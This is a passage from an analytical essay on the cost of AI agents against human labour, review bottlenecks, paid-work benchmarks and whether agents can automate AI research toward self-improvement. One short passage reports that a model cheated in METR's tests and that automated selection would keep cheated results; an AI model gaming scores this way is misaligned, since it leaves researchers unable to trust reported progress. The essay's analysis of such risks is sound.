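A result of 0.5 means the agent costs half as much as the person, and a result above 1 means the person is cheaper. Task length affects the result only through *P*, which here comes from Hamilton's curve for agents' success on longer tasks.

Reasonable inputs for early 2026 were a 50% horizon of 5 hours, a κ of 0.7, a person who costs $150 an hour, and review that takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task. An agent might use 80 steps at $0.22 each for every hour of human work, which comes to $17.60. The top of the fraction is then 17.60/150 + 0.2, or about 0.32. The agent succeeds at an 8-hour task 38% of the time, and each success costs on average 0.83 times as much as hiring a person. It succeeds at a 40-hour task 5% of the time, and each success costs 6.2 times as much. The 40-hour task takes between 19 and 20 attempts on average,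 and each attempt takes 8 hours to review, so the employer would spend about 156 hours checking work that a person could do in 40.

Both the horizon and the price have changed since then. METR's horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is a fair estimate for tidy software tasks, but OpenAI's results on its researchers' own tasks suggest about 3 hours for realistic work. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each freelance project. These projects take people 29 hours on average, so the limit comes to about $5 per hour of human work. The table shows the relative cost with these figures and everything else unchanged.

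| Task length for a person | 5-hour horizon, $17.60 | 16-hour horizon, $5 | 3-hour horizon, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 8 hours | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 40 hours | 6.2 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 80 hours | 40 | 2.0 | 230 |

With a 16-hour horizon, the agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 46 hours. Free computation would raise that limit only to 53 hours, because review accounts for $30 of the $35 spent on each hour's worth of work. Halving the review time instead would raise it to 73 hours. The cost of review is one reason agents caught on first in programming, where automatic tests do much of the checking.

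An employer can also split a long task. Using an agent for an 80-hour project costs twice as much as hiring a person if the agent has to complete it in one go, but only 36% as much as hiring a person if the project is split into ten 8-hour pieces. The employer could use the savings to pay someone to plan the pieces, check each one before the next begins, and put them together. The agent would then need only enough agency for a day's work, and the person would supply the rest.

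The formula assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed after a failure as on its first attempt. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, since it always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If the remaining tasks are coin flips, half of all first attempts succeed. But two-thirds of the failures come from tasks the agent can't do at all, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. At current prices an attempt costs 23% as much as a person, so that chance is too low to justify a second attempt. It is cheaper for the employer to try the agent once and give the task to a person if it fails. On average this costs 73% as much as using a person from the start, compared with the formula's estimate of 47%.

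It also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. Suppose the reviewer catches nine failures in ten, and the agent has a 16-hour horizon. About 5% of the 8-hour tasks that pass review will be wrong. For 40-hour tasks the share rises to 21%, even if the reviewer still catches nine in ten, because more of the work submitted for review is bad. To keep the share from rising, the reviewer has to catch a larger fraction of failures on longer tasks, which are usually harder to check.

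### A job of twenty tasks a day

Now suppose that an agent takes over from someone who handles 20 separate tasks a day, such as insurance claims, at 24 minutes each. It gets 5% of them wrong or gets stuck, and a person needs half an hour to rescue each one. (Hamilton's curve gives almost exactly this failure rate for 24-minute tasks with a 16-hour horizon. With a 3-hour horizon it would be about 16%, or three rescues a day.)

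If software reports every failure and the claims can wait, each agent needs half an hour of human help a day, so one person could look after the agents that replaced sixteen people. Most of those sixteen jobs would disappear, even though the agents still get stuck every day.

The result changes if some of the failures are silent, because a person must then check every task that appears to be finished.

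| How failures come to light | Human time per day | Agents one person can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports all of them | 30 minutes | 16 |
| Half are silent, and checking a task takes 5 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes | 3 or 4 |
| Half are silent, and checking a task takes 20 minutes | 7 hours | 1 |

If a person can check the agent's work on a claim in five minutes, the job changes from handling claims to reviewing them, and fewer people do it. If the check takes twenty minutes, the employer still needs a person all day and saves almost nothing. The agent is equally good in both cases, but in the second the reviewer has to repeat more of its work to find out whether it is right.

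Silent errors take longer to find when they are rarer. When half of the failures are silent, five-minute checks turn up one every two days, or about three and a quarter hours of checking per error. When only a tenth are silent, finding one takes about 16 hours of checking. At that point, an employer might reasonably stop checking if mistakes are easy to correct later, but not if a mistake could be a wrong dose of medicine.

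When later work uses a faulty result, the error takes longer to fix the later it is found. If a person needs ten minutes to correct each affected task, an error that has spread to six tasks adds an hour of work. After a week it might have spread to a hundred tasks, and correcting them would take nearly 17 hours, canceling more than two days of savings.

Some tasks can't wait. If an agent talks to customers by phone, somebody has to be available whenever it gets stuck, though helping it takes only half an hour a day. One person could cover four such agents, which would take two hours of an eight-hour day. If the requests for help came at random, about one in four of the affected customers would have to wait because that person was already busy.

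### Why automating most tasks need not automate the job

Each task in these examples stands alone, but many jobs consist of tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest or most poorly done task limits the output of the whole job. An agent that drafts a contract in a minute doesn't produce a hundred times as many signed contracts if a lawyer still has to read each draft and negotiate the terms.

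Programming provides the best evidence, because developers leave a record of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. It compares developers who adopted a tool with similar developers around the time of adoption, and measures coding activity by commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

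Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. Total use is a demanding measure, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may simply replace another. Those limits are less likely to explain the fall from 180% to the 30% increase in releases.

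Their explanation is that human work is the weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, either can do the work of both. In a standard formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

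Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays the same, Y rises by 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, Y could rise by only 26%. If the two were perfect substitutes, the same increase in A would have raised output by 90%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how an agent can transform one stage of the work and barely change the total.

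*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company after it set a "2x" target for its developers. AI came to write about 90% of its proposed code changes, and the number of proposals rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many proposals to review. The AI-written changes were also larger and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

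The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were also many more changes, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Developers accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, which is mildly reassuring, but the acceptance rate doesn't count silent errors that reviewers missed. In the cost model, the company had reduced *r*, and whether this saved money depends on mistakes that may take months to appear.

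This obstacle differs from the one in premise 3. The agents in both studies wrote plenty of code, and the limit came from the stages of work that people still handled. A more capable agent would remove that limit only by taking over those stages or by producing work that needs less checking.

### Benchmarks of paid work

The cost model needs success rates on real jobs, and two benchmarks now try to measure them. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which the best agent succeeded on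 2.5% of projects.

By June 2026 the best score was still 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which runs the index with the Center for AI Safety, said in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that she did not expect a rapid jump. Shortly afterwards, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, nearly four times the previous best. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from a better harness and larger budgets.

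Fable 5 is still slightly too unreliable to replace freelancers across the whole collection. If checking costs 20% of what the freelancer would charge, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time to save money, even if computation is free. Fable 5 succeeds 15.8% of the time, but another improvement as large as the last one would take it well above 20%. The early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an employer who can choose which projects to give an agent may already find it worth using for those, even though it isn't worth using for the average project.

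On the index's projects, agents did not fail more often when the work took people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The cost table's link between task length and failure comes from METR's tasks, which are mostly software, so an employer in another field should measure its own success rates.

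Scores are much higher on the other benchmark. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley collected nearly 1,500 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 industry experts. The experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing patients' survival times. A program compares the agent's files with a hidden reference. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun told FrontierNews.ai that the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

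Agents could complete about one task in four when that report appeared in July 2026. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, completing 45.9% of the 122 public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro tied for second with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. The tasks have changed since July, and the new version seems somewhat easier, since Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the earlier one. But much of the progress is real, because GPT-5.6 Sol, from the middle of the year, scored 30.3% on the new version.

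Gemini 4 Carbon also earned 77.4% of the available credit when partial results counted, so it did much of the work on many tasks that it failed. Partial work can be valuable if a person can quickly find and finish what is missing, but it may be worth nothing if the agent started from a wrong assumption.

The fees are small. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the leaderboard for the earlier version, estimates the cost of running all 147 of its tasks. The last two columns are calculated from that estimate.

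| Model | Tasks passed | Fees per task | Fees per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $9.12 | $24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | $7.48 | $22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | $2.16 | $7 |

$24 is almost nothing for work that takes an expert days. But finding out which 38% of the results are right is free only because the benchmark includes the correct files to compare them with. An employer doesn't have those files (if it did, it wouldn't need the agent), so it has to pay someone to check which results are right.

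The two benchmarks give different results partly because nobody has published scores for the newest models on the freelance projects. The Berkeley team also selected tasks that a program can grade, which tend to have a clear right answer. Neither benchmark covers a whole job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to accompany more practical use, but argue that even very high scores would not mean agents could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. The freelance projects, for example, exclude work that involves talking to the client. Finding out what a client wants often requires the most noticing and changing course.

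### What firms report

Companies use agents widely, but many cannot yet see the benefit in their accounts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. In a statement for Upwork (2026), the economist Nick Bloom describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which most firms reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

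Surveys may find little gain in profit because checking agents' work and rescuing agents that get stuck uses up much of what agents save. Firms may also take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, or executives may have based their answers on agents that were already out of date. Surveys of profit can't separate these explanations. They do count against the idea that agents are already replacing whole jobs on a large scale, because savings of that size would be hard to miss. They don't show that agents are useless, and if agents were, it would be odd for so many large firms to expand their use of them.

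Sehwag thinks agents are useful mainly to people who check their output. In her example, a task that took someone 30 minutes might take 10 with an agent's help. If a whole job consisted of such tasks, one person could do the work of three, but the employer would still need that person all day.

The freelance market shows some early signs of jobs changing in this way. According to Upwork, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Contracts in which experts use AI within an established profession grew by 72%, and earnings rose by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers and OpenAI when they use its models, so both have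 reasons to favour a story in which people and agents work together. Still, the pay figures roughly match the cost model, which predicts that pay will fall for simple production work and rise for expert work when drafts become cheap to produce but not to judge.

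## How much of AI research language models can do themselves

AI laboratories can gain more from agents than other employers can, because the work they delegate includes building better agents. According to premise 4, agents that are too weak for a job still can't remove the remaining bottlenecks by themselves. How plausible this is depends on what the bottlenecks are. Agents might discover a better way to train models, but greater agency won't give them more chips to test it on.

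### What stands between current models and superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list seven possible obstacles to progress in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Cole Wyeth, who called agents weak in the 2025 thread, is one of the co-authors. The obstacles are a shortage of training data, the cost in money and natural resources, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, difficulty forming new concepts, difficulty evaluating systems that outperform people, and a deliberate slowdown. The paper leaves open whether any of these would stop progress or only slow it.

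The difficulty with concepts, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier, resembles Benson-Tilsen's doubt about creativity. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. But no person with a pre-Newtonian education would have reached it in one step either. The example shows that big discoveries depend on many earlier ones, but not whether a model could make those earlier ones.

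Other writers put more weight on resources. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models can't become good at most work without data from doing it in the real world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses the computing power that experiments need, among other limits. (Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means that AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.) Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the training-environment company Mechanize, names both data and compute in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

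| Bottleneck | Who names it | Problem or resource |
|---|---|---|
| Learning as much from each example as people do | Demski | Problem |
| Continual learning | Patel | Problem |
| Original ideas and new concepts | Benson-Tilsen, Genewein and colleagues | Problem |
| Choosing what to research | OpenAI, Cunningham and colleagues | Problem |
| Long independent projects | Wyeth | Problem |
| Computing power for experiments | Cunningham and colleagues, Barnett | Resource |
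| Data from the real world | Reed, Barnett | Resource |

An agent could remove a problem by solving it, but better agents can only make a resource go further. For example, they can design smaller experiments, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips still has to choose which experiments to run. They also can't find out how customers respond to an offer without making it to customers.

### Models that help find what is missing

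People who expect scaling to lead to superintelligence usually expect larger models to help find whatever is missing, rather than to become superintelligent through scale alone. If they are right, premise 5 could be true and the conclusion still false, because these models might invent continual learning or help people invent it. The important threshold is then the minimum capability an agent needs to keep progress going, which may be far below superintelligence.

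Agents could sustain AI progress without having any research ideas. If they could do long but routine office work, their earnings could pay for a round of scaling that no laboratory can afford today, and the larger model might then be capable of research. Premise 3 is therefore relevant to superintelligence as well as to employment, since agents that can't hold jobs bring in less money for research.

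Faster programming alone would not be enough. One LessWrong commenter estimated that a researcher whose code was ready ten times as fast would make progress perhaps 50% faster at most, because she would still have to think of ideas and wait for training runs. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If agents do a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

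1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *k* at 10, a 50% gain implies that programming took up about 37% of her time. Even if programming were instant, the gain would be only about 59%. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including most of the thinking and some of the waiting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude produces more code, human review has become the bottleneck.

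The calculation describes one researcher working on one idea. Demski's backlog of untried ideas is a reason to expect more, because agents could implement many of them at the same time. How much this helps depends on how much computing power is available to test them.

The indirect route also does not require agents to do the research by themselves. If people choose the questions and agents do most of the labour, together they may find what is missing sooner than people would alone. Premise 4 would still be true in that case, but it would be much less reassuring to anyone who hoped that weak agents meant a long wait.

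### Discarding failed attempts and trying again

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, doubts that language models are generally intelligent, but he argues that a research laboratory can often discard the attempt when an agent gets stuck in a loop, whereas the same failure can ruin a shop. Much of the research on current models has a measurable result, such as a lower training error, a higher benchmark score or a finished proof. A program can therefore stop an unproductive attempt and start another without relying on the agent to notice that it is stuck. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. A language model proposes programs, and the system uses their scores to guide the search. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks.

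An agent that succeeds at a research task only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. But how well repeated attempts work depends heavily on the scoring. If the scoring program wrongly accepts just 1% of the failures, 300 attempts produce on average three real successes and three false ones, and somebody has to tell them apart. The attempts also have to be cheap. Trying 300 times to speed up a small program costs little, but 300 training runs at $10,000 each would cost $3 million.

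Agents can make scores less reliable by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A laboratory that automatically kept whatever scored best would also keep some results that scored well only because the agent cheated.

Ruthenis thinks research of this kind might reach its limit without producing general intelligence. His evidence is a type of mistake that he sees return in new models, even as individual examples get fixed. When a riddle resembles a famous one but has a different answer, a model often solves the famous one instead, and asking it to reflect doesn't reliably help. A person would need only a minute or two for such a riddle, so the mistake doesn't fit the view that models simply handle longer and longer tasks.

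If raising models' scores never gives them whatever ability they lack, automated research would only bring current methods to their limit sooner. The resulting system might need only hours for a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, yet still fall for a trick question or fail to produce a single new idea. Ruthenis admits he can't define a new idea precisely, which makes this prediction hard to test. He would also bet against models automating even the research whose results can be clearly scored.

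His argument may be wrong to assume that research driven by scores stays within existing methods. It is fairly easy to score how efficiently a model learns. The BabyLM Challenge, for instance, fixes the amount of training text and measures what the model can do afterwards. Agents could repeatedly try to improve that score, as they could with any other. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which a system built to raise benchmark scores discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights while in use.

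### What agents do inside the laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher was using agents' computation worth more than $600 a day at public prices. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

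eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour an agent spends repeating a failed fix counts the same as an hour in which it finds the bug.

The rise in agents' success rates is more informative. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. This count includes both one-line hints and long rescues, so it doesn't show how much human work remained. An agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out probably favours work with clear results, where agents do best.

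OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output of every kind grew during the year, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Output is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI wants to build next would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. So OpenAI's intern leaves two of the listed bottlenecks largely to people: choosing what to research and working independently for a long time.

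Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Lenient ratings would inflate both figures, so the increase is more reliable than either figure alone, provided the ratings stayed consistent. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because the tasks it led may have been mostly routine.

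Agents have become very good at reproducing published results. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This takes plenty of careful work, but the agent starts with the expected results, which are the main thing a researcher lacks in original research.

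There is also some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is evidence against the idea that language models can't choose a research direction, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and making one good decision in a project is easier than making a long series of them.

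*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a less favourable outside test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge work harshly when it takes a different approach from their own. Still, a check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. The agents had trouble producing work that experts considered worth having, even when they could do the programming, and METR's staff had a similar complaint about the evaluations that models designed for them.

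### When progress feeds itself

Agents that do only part of AI research will still speed it up. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with a toy model in which AI systems do all of the research and the number of chips is fixed.

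Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

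Which of these cases occurs depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
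|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days |

Even in the slowing case, software would improve quickly at first, by about thirtyfold in a little under a year if *r* were 0.7.

The best historical estimate of *r* that Forethought uses is about 1.4, from image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its guess to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements this figure misses, such as new capabilities. But computing power was growing throughout this history, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. Because that range includes values above and below 1, it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. It also applies only once AI systems have automated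 all AI research, which they haven't done.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies before full automation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their estimate, the condition is

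*r* × *q* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *q* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The estimate of *r* comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The condition is then met if each point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

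To see how close laboratories are, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity when the older model came out in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to reach the threshold, which would require a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

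The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the laboratories further below the threshold. A twofold gain would come to only about 4% per point. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

The largest uncertainty, however, is whether 9% is too low for recent models. It is an average over more than a year, and early agents probably helped much less than recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. So we can't tell from the average whether the newest models have crossed it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

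### Experiments and contact with the economy

Computing power is the most direct physical limit on this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory had a million more AI researchers, they would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Forethought has several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop runs once the result is clear. They could also learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs that take months would also cause delays,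 but a laboratory could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten them.

Small experiments help less if the best ideas work only at large scale, and there is evidence that many past improvements were of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. A laboratory with *A* and *T* both at 100 has a capability of 10,000. If its agents raise *A* to 1,000, capability stays exactly where it was until the laboratory gets more chips.

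Agents will also improve some parts of AI development faster than others. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that agents make one of them a hundred times as efficient. Training would still need about half as much computing power as before, because the other process hasn't changed. Progress could therefore speed up while agents improve the parts that are easy to check, then slow down until they learn to improve the rest.

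Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects similar friction throughout AI development, with more waste and repetition as laboratories add agents and computing power. This would be a form of the looping problem at the level of a whole laboratory. The essay also predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. These are expectations rather than measured results.

However, AI systems that do research can be added much faster than human researchers. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues note that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computing power from other work. The extra researchers would relieve a shortage of thinking but worsen a shortage of experiments, because they would use chips that the experiments need.

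Reed's objection would apply even with unlimited computing power. He argues that a laboratory cut off from the economy could produce models that excel on its own benchmarks without becoming superintelligent at most other things. In programming, the text that models learn from is the work itself, whereas people have written plenty of advice about raising money from investors but hardly any record of the steps they took and what resulted. He thinks simulations don't solve this because nobody knows how customers or voters will react until they do.

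Automated researchers could invent an agent that learns quickly on the job, then send it out to learn. Reed replies that they couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. This seems too strong, since people start new jobs after practising on other things, and a laboratory can at least test whether an agent learns unfamiliar games and tools. Its agents also already work for paying customers, some of whom may be willing to share data. Reed's argument is more convincing about speed, because an agent that has to learn from a year of a company's results must wait a year for them, however quickly it thinks.

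### Mathematics without a shopkeeper's skills

Wyeth based premise 4 on a weak suspicion that serious research needs the same agency as running a vending machine business. The best counterexample so far comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a solution that breaks down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and candidate refutations of a well-known assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

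In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unpublished model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

If even a few of the major results hold up, language models seem able to do serious mathematical research without the agency needed to run a shop. Vending-Bench results for other strong models give little reason to think that a model's business skill limits its ability to prove theorems. But nobody has published a Vending-Bench score for the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, and it might run a shop well.

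Proving existing conjectures leaves out much of what makes other research hard. The systems didn't have to decide which conjectures were worth proving. If the formal statement is correct, Lean can reject a bad proof without a person reading it, which makes this an ideal field for Ruthenis's method of discarding failures and starting again. Because failures are discarded, a collection of successful proofs can't show how often the systems got stuck. A mathematical problem also stays the same while a system works on it, whereas an agent that runs a shop has to keep up with deliveries and customers.

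Ruthenis also thinks that models could automate most formal mathematics without having new ideas. They can draw on far more known theorems than any person and keep track of far more of an argument at once. They may be able to use an obscure existing trick to solve some problems where a person would have to invent something. He distinguishes this from creating a new field such as information theory, where there was no statement to prove until somebody had found the right concepts. The 2026 results don't show whether the models recombined known ideas or invented new ones. Mathematicians may be able to judge that better once they have studied the proofs and seen whether other people find uses for the ideas in them.

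Agency matters more in AI research than in proving theorems, but less than in running a shop. Agents can do some of the research without it, because many results have scores and an agent stuck in a loop can start again. But a score may take days of computing to obtain, and it may not predict whether an idea works in a larger model. Thousands of failed training runs also cost a laboratory much more than thousands of failed proofs. An agent that notices after two experiments that an idea is hopeless, and doesn't run another twenty, leaves more chips for everyone else.

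## The probabilities people give, and how to read them

Noosphere89, the commenter who blamed missing memory in the July 2025 thread, wrote that if language models don't scale to better agency, he would put a much lower probability on their automating the remaining bottlenecks to superintelligence. He called this "a reasonable hypothesis to hold" and added, "I'd put about 52% probability on this currently".

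It isn't obvious what "this" refers to, but the most natural reading is the hypothesis he had just mentioned, that models will not scale to better agency. The 52% is not his probability that models automate the bottlenecks, because he said only that he would lower that probability and gave no figure for it. The number is also very unlikely to apply to the whole if-then statement, because that statement describes his own beliefs, and he would presumably be much more than 52% sure of those.

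On the natural reading, he thought premise 5, that scaling will not supply agency, was slightly more likely to be true than false. He set no deadline, and he didn't say how much better agency would have to get or how low "much lower" is. We learn little from a probability this close to a half except that he couldn't decide.

### From agency to automated research

To turn the 52% into a forecast about automation, we need two more numbers. Let S mean that scaling yields agency, and let B mean that language models automate the remaining bottlenecks. Then

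P(B) = P(S) × P(B|S) + P(not S) × P(B|not S).

The vertical line means "given", so P(B|S) is the chance that models automate the bottlenecks if scaling yields agency. Noosphere89's 52% is P(not S), which makes P(S) 48%. He gave neither conditional probability, so the values here are only an illustration. If models with good agency had an 80% chance of automating the bottlenecks, and models without it had a 10% chance, P(B) would be 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.1, or about 44%.

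If he had meant 52% as P(B), the same two conditional probabilities would imply a P(S) of 60%. A reader who misread the sentence this way would therefore think he mildly believes in scaling, when he is mildly sceptical of it.

The table changes one input at a time by 20 percentage points, except that the last one can fall by only 10.

| Input | Starting value | If it is lower | If it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
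| Chance that scaling yields agency | 48% | 28%, so P(B) is 30% | 68%, so P(B) is 58% |
| Chance of automation with agency | 80% | 60%, so P(B) is 34% | 100%, so P(B) is 53% |
| Chance of automation without agency | 10% | 0%, so P(B) is 38% | 30%, so P(B) is 54% |

With these values, the result depends most on P(S), the chance that scaling yields agency. Changing P(S) by 20 percentage points changes the result by 14, because the two conditional probabilities are 70 points apart. Changing either conditional probability by 20 points changes the result by about 10.

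Premise 4 is about that gap. Someone who thinks research needs a shopkeeper's agency will think it is wide. Someone who agrees with Demski that cheap coding agents would clear a huge backlog of ideas will think it is much narrower, at least if B includes people and models removing the bottlenecks together. If the chance of automation without agency is 60% instead of 10%, P(B) rises to about 70%, and raising P(S) by another 20 points adds only 4 points to P(B), so whether scaling yields agency hardly matters to the forecast.

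### The other numbers in the thread

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen attributes to Demski a probability of about 50% for a fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and 60% for AGI by 2030. In the comments, Demski listed 60%, 50% and 30% as figures he had given during the debate. He didn't say there what the 30% was for, so it can't be compared with the other two.

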